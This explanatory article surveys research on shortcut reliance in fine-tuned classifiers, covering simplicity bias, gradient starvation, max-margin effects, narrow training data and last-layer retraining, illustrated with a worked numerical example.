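# Shortcut reliance in classifiers fine-tuned on a narrow domain, and the limits of domain-adversarial training

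## What a shortcut is, and how a fine-tuned classifier comes to have one

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a classifier's training data but not reliably in the setting where people will use the classifier. Shortcut reliance is a trained classifier's tendency to base its decisions on such a cue. It is easy to overlook because the usual test uses examples from the same source as the training data, where the shortcut still works. Domain-adversarial training, one family of remedies, is meant to make a network's internal features look the same whatever source an input came from.

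*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone, having learned little about pneumonia itself.

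### From a pretrained network to a classifier

Supervised fine-tuning turns a general-purpose network into a classifier. For text, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set out a recipe that is still in use. Their network first learned from about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled books and Wikipedia articles, largely by filling in words that the researchers had hidden. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. The network reads a text $x$ and computes a vector of numbers $h(x)$, the representation, which BERT takes from a marker at the front of every input. A new final layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the representation into probabilities:

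$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j \cdot h(x)}}$$

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one example with correct label $y$ is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. The loss is 0.01 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 4.6 when a confident mistake leaves the correct label with only 0.01. In the smaller version of BERT, the representation has 768 entries, so a two-class final layer adds only 1,536 weights to about 110 million existing ones, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Devlin and colleagues remark that the vector at the front marker is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, so the labelled examples play a large part in determining what it encodes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same design and adds that using this single vector discards useful information present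 in other parts of the network.

The loss depends only on the probabilities, so a network that uses the lungs and a network that uses the metal token have the same loss if they give the same probabilities for the training scans.

### Domains, and what makes one narrow

A domain is a source or setting of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a dataset or a text generator. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets from practical applications. It models each domain $d$ as a fixed distribution $P_d$ over inputs and labels, and the training distribution as a mixture $\sum_d q_d P_d$ with weights $q_d$. Its domains include 5 hospitals, 323 wildlife cameras and 2,586 writers of product reviews. Training data is narrow when nearly all the weight falls on one domain or on a few very similar ones.

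The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the classifier must work. In-distribution testing uses new examples from the training sources, while out-of-distribution testing uses sources absent from training. Koh and colleagues found that standard training did substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution on every dataset in the benchmark. However, they had chosen the datasets because they showed this drop, and they also list cases where changing the source caused no such drop, such as classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews by different users. A new source is therefore a reason to test the classifier again, but it doesn't prove that the classifier will fail.

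Narrow data makes accidental regularities look dependable. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* that when a class has few training images, those images tend to share a context, as when speedboats appear against the sea. They trained one network on a balanced image collection and another on a version in which some classes were rare, then compared maps of the image regions behind each prediction. The maps agreed closely for common classes and much less for rare ones. This result fits their explanation, but the evidence is indirect because two networks can use different regions without either relying on a shortcut.

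### Shortcuts and core features

A core feature is a property of the input whose relation to the label holds in every setting of interest. Many papers call this an "invariant feature" and call a shortcut a "spurious feature". Whether a cue is a core feature or a shortcut depends on where the classifier will be used. A hospital's token is a good predictor if the classifier will only read scans from the same hospitals, with the same patients, but it becomes a shortcut once the classifier has to work elsewhere.

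Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. Shape was the intended rule, but nothing in the training data indicated that. New pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule a classifier has learned, because all three give the right answers. A simple network trained on the task classified such pictures well, but fell to random guessing when the researchers controlled for location.

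In that example, as is usual, the shortcut does no damage until the source changes. Some shortcuts lower accuracy even before then. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks such as classifying tissue slides and fabrics, where the useful information lies in fine texture. Their networks relied on coarse variations in the image, such as shading. Filtering these out of both training and test images raised in-distribution accuracy by up to 10% and out-of-distribution accuracy by up to 40%. Some large pretrained networks showed the same weakness when the researchers froze them and trained only a new final layer, so extensive pretraining does not guarantee protection.

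### How data can change between domains

Three kinds of change call for different treatment. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the relation $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Moving to a hospital with older patients is an example, provided that the same scan still implies the same probability of disease. A classifier can still do badly there if its training data included few scans from older patients.

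In label shift, the frequency of each class, $p(y)$, changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. If the new frequencies are known, one can correct the predictions by multiplying each predicted probability by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

The third change is in the relation between a cue and the label. The distribution $p(s \mid y)$ of a cue $s$ differs between domains, so the probability of the label given the cue differs too. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a change in how inputs depend on the label "mechanism shift". Reweighting class frequencies cannot correct this shift, because the cue now carries different information.

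The X-ray case connects the last two kinds. Pneumonia rates differed among the training hospitals, and this difference in class frequency made the hospital's marks predictive in the pooled data. In the extreme case, every training example from a given source has the same label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) points out that collections of malicious and harmless prompts often have this form, so any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the class.

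### Two meanings of "non-robust"

A shortcut is "non-robust" if the cue's link to the label breaks when the source of data changes, which is the relevant sense for a classifier that moves between domains. In a separate literature, the word describes cues that break under adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an input that an attacker chooses to cause an error.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave that second sense a formal definition. With labels $y$ of $-1$ or $+1$, a feature $f$ is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some positive $\rho$, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if a positive correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ of every input:

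$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" shows that useful but non-robust features exist. In its experiment, images were altered imperceptibly until a standard network assigned them to a different class, and then relabelled with that class. Every label looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images still did well on the original, unaltered test set. The imperceptible patterns therefore predict the label in the original images too.

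The definition from Ilyas and colleagues involves an attacker and a single distribution, while a shortcut is defined across two distributions, without an attacker. The metal token, for example, is a shortcut that a faint perturbation would hardly erase. The two ideas overlap somewhat, since Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning. But *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of adversarial examples that use no predictive feature of the data and exploit only blind spots in a particular set of weights.

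Training a classifier to resist adversarial perturbations can increase its reliance on shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, examined twenty image classifiers trained on adversarially perturbed inputs and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did. Their analysis of a linear model suggests that using spurious features makes the model harder to attack. If the total size of the perturbation is limited, an attacker can concentrate it on the core features when the model uses only those, but must spread it out when the model uses spurious features as well. When the limit applies to each feature separately, the model comes to rely on spurious features only if they have a larger scale than the core features.

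In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found exceptions in theory and on synthetic data. When the perturbations had a per-feature limit and the spurious correlation was moderately strong, they reduced reliance on the spurious feature. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the data, and a claim of robustness in one sense doesn't support a claim of robustness in the other. In domain-adversarial training, the adversary is instead a second classifier that predicts the domain from the representation, and the input is left unchanged.

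### Measuring a classifier

A detector usually outputs a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which an input counts as positive. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of positives flagged) against the false-positive rate (the share of negatives flagged) as the threshold moves. The area under this curve, AUROC, summarises performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5.

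A working detector operates at a single point on that curve, often far to the left. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) built a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the data a language model processes. They argue that such a detector needs a very low false-positive rate because harmless inputs far outnumber attacks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their detector caught 65.3% of the attacks in their benchmark, while an earlier detector, PromptGuard, caught 9.4%. If a service received a million harmless inputs and a thousand attacks, their detector would, at these rates, raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch about 653 attacks.

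Performance at false-positive rates below 0.1% can change AUROC by at most 0.001, because that part of the curve is only 0.001 wide. This is why it makes sense to also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports it at a false-positive rate of 1%, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) at 1%, 5% and 10%.

Average accuracy can also hide a shortcut within a single dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided examples into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value, and reported accuracy on the worst group. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. They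 also tested a fine-tuned BERT on deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Words such as "never" were associated with contradiction in the training data, and the model scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

Worst-group accuracy is still a standard measure to report alongside average accuracy, but it also depends on where the test data came from. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method with a strong worst-group score lost about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

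### A running example

A small artificial example makes these ideas precise. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability in both domains. A core cue $c$ agrees with the label 85% of the time in both domains. A shortcut cue $s$ agrees with it 95% of the time in source domain A but only 50% of the time in target domain B. The two cues are independent given the label. In 10,000 examples from each domain, the expected counts are as follows:

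| Cues that agree with the label | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both $c$ and $s$ | 8,075 | 4,250 |
| Only $c$ | 425 | 4,250 |
| Only $s$ | 1,425 | 750 |
| Neither | 75 | 750 |

The relation between $s$ and the label changes, with the probability that $y = +1$ given $s = +1$ falling from 0.95 in A to 0.5 in B. The classes stay balanced, so there is no label shift.

In Wang and colleagues' setup, the spurious attribute matches the label at the same rates, 95% in training and 50% at test, but the core attribute always matches it. Their classifier receives only a noisy version of each attribute. By their formulas, a core feature whose two clusters lie a little more than one standard deviation from the dividing line would yield about 85% accuracy alone. An imperfect core cue can therefore represent a property that always matches the label but is hard to detect.

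A rule that follows $s$ alone scores 95% in A and 50% in B, while a rule that follows $c$ alone scores 85% in both. Worst-group accuracy distinguishes the two rules without data from B. The $s$ rule is wrong on every example in the groups where $s$ disagrees with the label, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%, compared with 85% for the $c$ rule. A fine-tuned network may combine the two cues in any proportion, and training on A favours $s$ because it predicts the label better there.

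## Why supervised fine-tuning prefers the shortcut

In the running example, training favours the shortcut $s$ because it lowers the loss in domain A more than the core cue $c$ does. But networks also rely on shortcuts when the core cue predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut adds nothing. The minimum of the loss cannot explain this, and most explanations instead concern how gradient descent reaches a solution.

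### The best predictor in the training domain

The two classes are equally common and the cues are independent given the label, so Bayes' rule turns the evidence from the cues into a sum of log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,s)}{P(y=-1\mid c,s)} = c\,\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} + s\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 1.73\,c + 2.94\,s$$

This predictor has the lowest possible expected cross-entropy loss in A using the two cues. When the cues agree, it gives their common answer a probability of 99.1%. When they disagree, it gives the answer indicated by $s$ a probability of 77.0%. It therefore makes the same decisions as a rule that follows $s$ alone, and $c$ affects only its confidence.

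| Predictor | Loss in A | Accuracy in A | Loss in B | Accuracy in B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $c$ alone | 0.42 | 85% | 0.42 | 85% |
| $s$ alone | 0.20 | 95% | 1.52 | 50% |
| Both, weighted as above | 0.14 | 95% | 1.00 | 50% |

The best predictor for domain A has a loss of 1.00 in domain B, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 50%.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves that logistic regression with unlimited data learns these log-odds weights for any number of shortcuts, if the cues are independent given the label. Because the weights add up, several weak shortcuts can outweigh a stronger core feature. Two shortcuts that each match the label 75% of the time each have a weight of 1.10, for a total of 2.20, against 1.73 for $c$. If both point to the wrong label, the classifier gets the example wrong even when $c$ is right.

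The $s$ rule scores ten points higher than the $c$ rule on a validation set from domain A, so a developer who uses that set to choose the learning rate or the stopping point is selecting for the shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, measured how much the selection criterion matters on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where gender is a shortcut for predicting blond hair. A standard network reached 72.8% worst-group accuracy when they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but only 57.5% when they used average accuracy over the two classes.

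The same gap appears between hospitals. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained standard networks from scratch and selected them using in-distribution data. The networks classified tissue slides with 95.2% accuracy for the training hospitals and 78.3% for a new one.

Fine-tuned language models perform worse when a spurious cue matches the label less often than it did in training. In *Causal Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Language Models for Robust Test Time Adaptation*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues planted a cue that matched the label in 90% of the training texts. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.9 when the cue also matched in 90% of the test texts. It fell to 71.2 when the cue matched in half of them and to 49.2 when it matched in 10%.

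### Simplicity bias

If $c$ always matched the label, its log-odds weight would be infinite and $s$ would be redundant. Puli and colleagues point out that many image tasks are close to this case. For example, a bird's body is enough to tell whether it is a waterbird, regardless of the background. Networks trained on such tasks still use the background.

One explanation is that gradient descent learns simple features first and then has little left to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best accuracy from it. A linear feature needs one piece, a single threshold, while a "5-slab" feature needs four because the two classes occupy five alternating bands along one axis.

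In one experiment, researchers trained networks on inputs with one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a trained network used, they replaced the values of some features with random draws unrelated to the label. Scrambling the linear feature alone reduced the network's performance to chance, while scrambling all 49 slab features left its ranking of the examples perfect and its raw outputs almost unchanged. The same kinds of network were able to learn the slab features, reaching 100% accuracy on them when the linear feature was absent. Similarly, when each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, four standard architectures used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

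Another experiment most closely matches the running example, but with the accuracies reversed. The linear feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while every 7-slab feature predicted it perfectly. Even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, the networks still relied on the linear feature alone and scored about 95% on test data. Networks can therefore use a simple feature instead of a more predictive complex one, even when this lowers in-distribution accuracy.

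Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. One input is a linear feature, one is a 3-slab feature, and the rest are noise. In the 3-slab feature, one class sits at 0 and the other at $-1$ and $1$. Early in training, the weight on an input grows roughly in proportion to that input's correlation with the label. This correlation is strong for the linear feature but almost zero for the slab feature, because the two outer slabs cancel out. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the linear feature are large, those on the slab feature have barely changed, and the test error is already tiny. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which is exactly zero for any example that the network classifies correctly by a large enough margin, so those examples stop contributing to training.

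These datasets are artificial, and a definition based on boundary pieces is hard to apply to a photograph or a paragraph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues responded in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) with a rigorous general definition, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer. Puli and colleagues also object that simplicity bias describes what a network learns early, and doesn't by itself explain why the network doesn't later come to rely on a more predictive feature.

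### Gradient starvation

The cross-entropy loss offers an answer to that objection. Write $m = y f(x)$ for an example's margin, where $f(x)$ is the network's raw score and $m$ is positive when the answer is right. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the strength with which the example pulls on the weights is its slope:

$$\left|\frac{d}{dm}\ln(1+e^{-m})\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At $m=0$ this is 0.5. Once the shortcut has raised the margin to 5, it falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. An example that the model already classifies confidently using the shortcut therefore contributes almost nothing to learning the core feature, even if the core feature is plainly present in it.

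*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) analysed it formally in very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of the weights. The paper defined a feature's strength as how much the weights along its direction move the outputs. It proved that when the learning of two features is coupled, making the stronger one stronger lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

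The proposed remedy penalises the squared size of the network's outputs, which stops margins from growing and so keeps the gradients from vanishing. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty had four settings, tuned separately for each class.

They also tested it on coloured digits, where colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training examples and in 10% of test examples. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. When the researchers removed the digit and left only the colour, both the standard and the penalised network scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. The penalised network had also learned the digit's shape, and its predictions could follow shape over colour when the two conflicted. This experiment is weaker evidence for starvation than it appears, because a quarter of the labels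 were random errors. Shape could predict at most 75% of the labels, so colour was the better cue in training, and the objective alone would favour it, as it favours $s$ in domain A. The researchers also tuned the settings on the test environment.

Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation, the failure to learn weaker features, may protect a network from overfitting when the dominant feature also predicts the label in the test data.

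### The preference for large margins

Puli and colleagues looked for a case in which neither simplicity nor a lack of information could explain a model's reliance on a shortcut. Each input had 300 coordinates: the label itself, a shortcut multiplied by $B=10$, and 298 coordinates of random noise. The shortcut matched the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. Both features are linear, and a weight of 1 on the label coordinate solves the task. Ordinary logistic regression on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy, with a loss near $10^{-9}$, but less than 40% test accuracy.

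Their explanation starts from a known property of gradient descent. When a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, the log loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the weight vector $w$ approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier. The max-margin classifier is the shortest $w$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

The shortest vector need not be the one that uses the core feature. Suppose that only one training example conflicts with the shortcut:

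1. Using the label coordinate alone takes a weight of 1, so $w$ has length 1.
2. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives every other example a margin of 1, because the shortcut's values are ten times larger. The conflicting example gets $-1$.
3. That example's noise vector has a squared length of about 298. Adding 2/298 of it to the weights, with the sign of the example's label, raises its margin from $-1$ to 1.
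4. The resulting $w$ has a length of about 0.15. The added noise disturbs the other margins a little, and correcting for this lengthens $w$ somewhat, but it stays far below 1.

The classifier has used the shortcut for nearly everything and memorised the exception. At test time the noise is new, so the memorised part is useless and conflicting examples come out wrong. With $n$ training examples, $k$ of them conflicting, and $d$ coordinates, Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more than the core feature, with high probability, for large $n$ when

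$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\, k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

for some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. In words, conflicts must be rare, there must be enough noise to memorise them with, and the shortcut must have a large scale. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples, so excess capacity is not a requirement.

If large margins cause shortcut reliance, a loss that discourages them should reduce it. Puli and colleagues tried four such losses, including the output penalty from the work on starvation, and worst-group accuracy rose on every dataset. It rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments. They note that the penalty works on their 300-coordinate data even though the central assumption behind the starvation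 proof fails there. They attribute its success to more even margins.

Later work limits this account. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied linear networks trained on clustered data, where most clusters share the shortcut. They show that as the output penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared-error training would give, which still leans towards the larger clusters. This effect depends on spread within the clusters and disappears when they are very tight, which helps to reconcile it with the result of Puli and colleagues. In their data, the core coordinate equals the label exactly, so a rule that uses it alone can give every example the same margin. If the core feature varies within each class, such a rule may not exist, and evening out the margins no longer singles out the core feature.

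### Two kinds of skew in the data

The max-margin argument requires noise or some other irregularity in the data. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, begin with a dataset that has none. Its core feature equals the label, its shortcut takes two values, and the inputs form the four corners of a rectangle. The max-margin classifier on this dataset ignores the shortcut, however strongly it correlates with the label. They then identify two properties of training data that change this outcome.

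They call the first a geometric skew. In image data, they found, a linear classifier needs a longer weight vector to separate more examples, probably because larger samples include harder cases. Let $r$ be the length needed to classify just the conflicting examples by the core features, divided by the length needed to classify all examples that way. When conflicts are few, $r$ is small. It is then cheaper to let the shortcut handle the majority and to use the core features only for the exceptions. With the shortcut scaled to $\pm 1$, its weight $w_s$ in the max-margin classifier satisfies

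$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. As $r$ approaches 1, the upper bound forces it to zero.

A statistical skew arises from stopping training after a finite time, and it affects even the four-corner dataset. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first update follows the average correlation. If the shortcut matches the label with probability $p$, this pushes its weight up in proportion to $2p-1$. Later updates would remove that weight, but gradients shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, for data without a geometric skew, the shortcut's contribution relative to the core feature's is at most of order

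$$\frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{\ln t}$$

after training time $t$, with a lower bound that shrinks equally slowly. At that rate, halving the shortcut's share means squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of every image, one in which the shortcut matched the label and one in which it conflicted. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so it leaves the geometry unchanged, yet networks trained on the imbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

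### What narrow data adds

These accounts differ on the mechanism, but conflicting examples matter in most of them. Such examples keep the loss high for a model that uses only the shortcut, and narrow data contains few of them. Domain A has 500 among its 10,000 examples. If a narrower source of the same size had only 10, the log-odds weight of $s$ would rise from 2.94 to 6.91, and a network could memorise the exceptions more easily.

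In the extreme case, as in the prompt collections that Fomin described, each source has a single class, so no training example contradicts a shortcut based on the source. The core feature may also separate the classes perfectly, but nothing in the labels distinguishes it from a mark of the source, such as formatting or length.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, show how pooling creates such links. Suppose that a relevant factor $u$ and an irrelevant factor $v$ are independent within each of two equally large datasets, but that the datasets share no values of either factor. In the combined data, each factor reveals the source and therefore carries information about the other. Measured on a scale from 0 to 1, their shared information is

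$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{4 + C}$$

where $C$ is the total diversity of the factors within the two datasets, in bits of entropy. With no diversity the link is complete, and with 4 bits it is 0.5. Greater diversity weakens the link only in relative terms, since $u$ and $v$ always share the one bit that identifies the source. For a classifier whose two classes are the two sources, that bit is the whole label. Overlap between the datasets is what breaks the link, because a shared value no longer reveals where an example came from.

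The study's main case was a collection of over a million robot demonstrations, combined from many separate datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three robot-control models trained on this collection all reached for a coke can instead, a task that occurred only in a different part of the training data.

### More data from the same domain

Whether extra data helps depends on which of these situations applies. In the running example, the core cue is imperfect and the shortcut carries information that the core cue lacks. Training on ten million examples from A would bring the fitted weights closer to 1.73 and 2.94, but accuracy in B would stay at 50%. A larger validation set would only give a more precise estimate of the 95% accuracy in A.

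If the core feature is sufficient, more data can reduce reliance on the shortcut. At a fixed rate of conflict, the number of conflicting examples $k$ grows with the sample while the number of noise coordinates stays the same. Memorising those examples becomes harder, and Puli and colleagues' condition on $d$ eventually fails. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a related result for linear regression where the target depends only on the core feature and noise. Without regularisation, and with many more examples than input dimensions, the fitted model barely uses the spurious feature.

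That result weakens with regularisation. Ridge regularisation penalises large weights, which favours spreading weight across correlated features. Bombari and Mondelli show that the penalty strength with the lowest in-distribution test error lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty on data from the same domain therefore brings back some of the reliance that a large sample would have removed. The statistical skew also persists, because its bound depends on the proportion of conflicting examples, not their number.

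With single-class sources, more data changes nothing, because the number of conflicting examples stays at zero.

Changing the fine-tuning data can help. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on a fixed number of examples and varied how many of them involved misleading correlations. As the variety of these correlations increased, the models became more accurate on types of correlation absent from training. They also became less accurate on ordinary examples, so they may have replaced one shortcut with another.

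### Whether larger pretrained models are less affected

Pretraining could change which feature is easiest to learn, since a network that already detects bird shapes needs only a small adjustment to use them. Recent results suggest that pretraining sometimes keeps a classifier from relying on the shortcut, but not dependably.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) tracked one component of a pretrained image model that responded to annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. The component responded to them on 61.5% of images before the model was fine-tuned on X-rays and on 62.5% afterwards, including 121 of the 123 images on which it had responded before. The paper suggests that fine-tuning reinforced this behaviour, but a rise of one percentage point is better evidence that the behaviour persisted.

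Fine-tuning can also introduce shortcuts. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned language models on four classification benchmarks, then removed the smaller components of the resulting weight change. On CivilComments, this reduced the accuracy gap for the groups affected by the shortcut by a factor of up to five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Much of the shortcut reliance on that benchmark came from the fine-tuning update and could be partly separated from what the models had learned about the task.

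Other experiments found little reliance on shortcuts. *Belief-Sim* (2026) reports how often the predictions of fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models changed when researchers removed a suspected shortcut from the input. On one dataset, the rate was near zero for models with only the final layer trained and usually small for fully fine-tuned models. On the second dataset, the highest rate was 11%, for a fully fine-tuned Qwen model; when only the final layer was trained, the rate was zero. This test covers only the shortcuts that researchers thought to remove. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on data with 10% and 90% spurious examples, on tasks such as mathematics and question answering. The higher proportion often, but not always, harmed the models' performance.

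Increasing model size alone sometimes reduces shortcut reliance. In their work on texture, Şirin and colleagues found that large pretrained models could rely less on coarse shading than smaller networks did, but some of these models were considerably less accurate than small networks trained from scratch on images with the shortcut filtered out.

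## What fine-tuning does to features the model already had

A classifier that fails in a new domain may lack the core feature, or it may compute the feature but give it too little weight. Refitting the final layer is enough to correct the weight, but it can't recover a feature that is missing from the representation. In that case, the developer has to change the representation itself.

Accuracy does not distinguish the two conditions. In the running example, a network that encodes both $c$ and $s$ can make exactly the same decisions as one that encodes only $s$.

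### Checking whether the feature is there

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed that a network can learn the core feature, here the bird, and still misclassify images when the background conflicts with it. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they placed the test birds on plain grey, the same network scored 94.0% on its worse class, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

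Removing the shortcut from the input is an imperfect test, because the blank region can also be a cue. Kirichenko and colleagues also used images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a harder picture. A blank space resembles a 1 more than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. They therefore froze the network and fitted a probe to its representation, using data in which the digit did not predict the label.

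When the digit predicted every training label, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. The probe still recovered the core feature with high accuracy when the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. Shah and colleagues had found that networks used only the digit when it was paired with these photographs. But when the digit predicted the wrong label for 1% of the training images, the probe came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the photographs alone.

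Probe results need a baseline, since even untrained networks preserve some information about their inputs. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested probes that predict properties of synthetic scenes, such as the positions of animals. Predictions from DINOv3, a large image network pretrained without labels, had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true values. When the same network had random weights, the correlation was still 0.51.

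### Refitting the final layer

Last-layer retraining turns this probe into a repair. The developer trains the network as usual, freezes everything except the final layer, and fits a new final layer on data in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues took this balanced data from the validation sets of four benchmarks:

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
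|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These worst-group scores are close to the 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% reached by a method that uses group labels to train the whole network. On these benchmarks, then, most of the damage that such methods can repair is in the final layer.

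The running example shows why average accuracy falls. A balanced subset of the data from A can contain the 500 examples in which $s$ disagrees with the label and 500 in which it agrees. Since $s$ is right only half the time in this subset, refitting on it reduces the log-odds weight of $s$ from 2.94 to zero, while the weight of $c$ stays at 1.73. The refitted classifier is 85% accurate in both domains, 35 points better than before in B and 10 points worse in A. If the representation contained only $s$, the refitted classifier would perform at chance.

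Refitting only the final layer can also reduce shortcut reliance only partly. Ordinary image networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the final layer of one such network on images whose original texture had been replaced, and the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The old representation contained some information about shape, but much less than a network can learn.

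### What data the repair needs

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that last-layer retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. When the held-out data was less balanced, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out data while keeping the amount of data constant. Some earlier work had reported that retraining helps even when the two are equally unbalanced.

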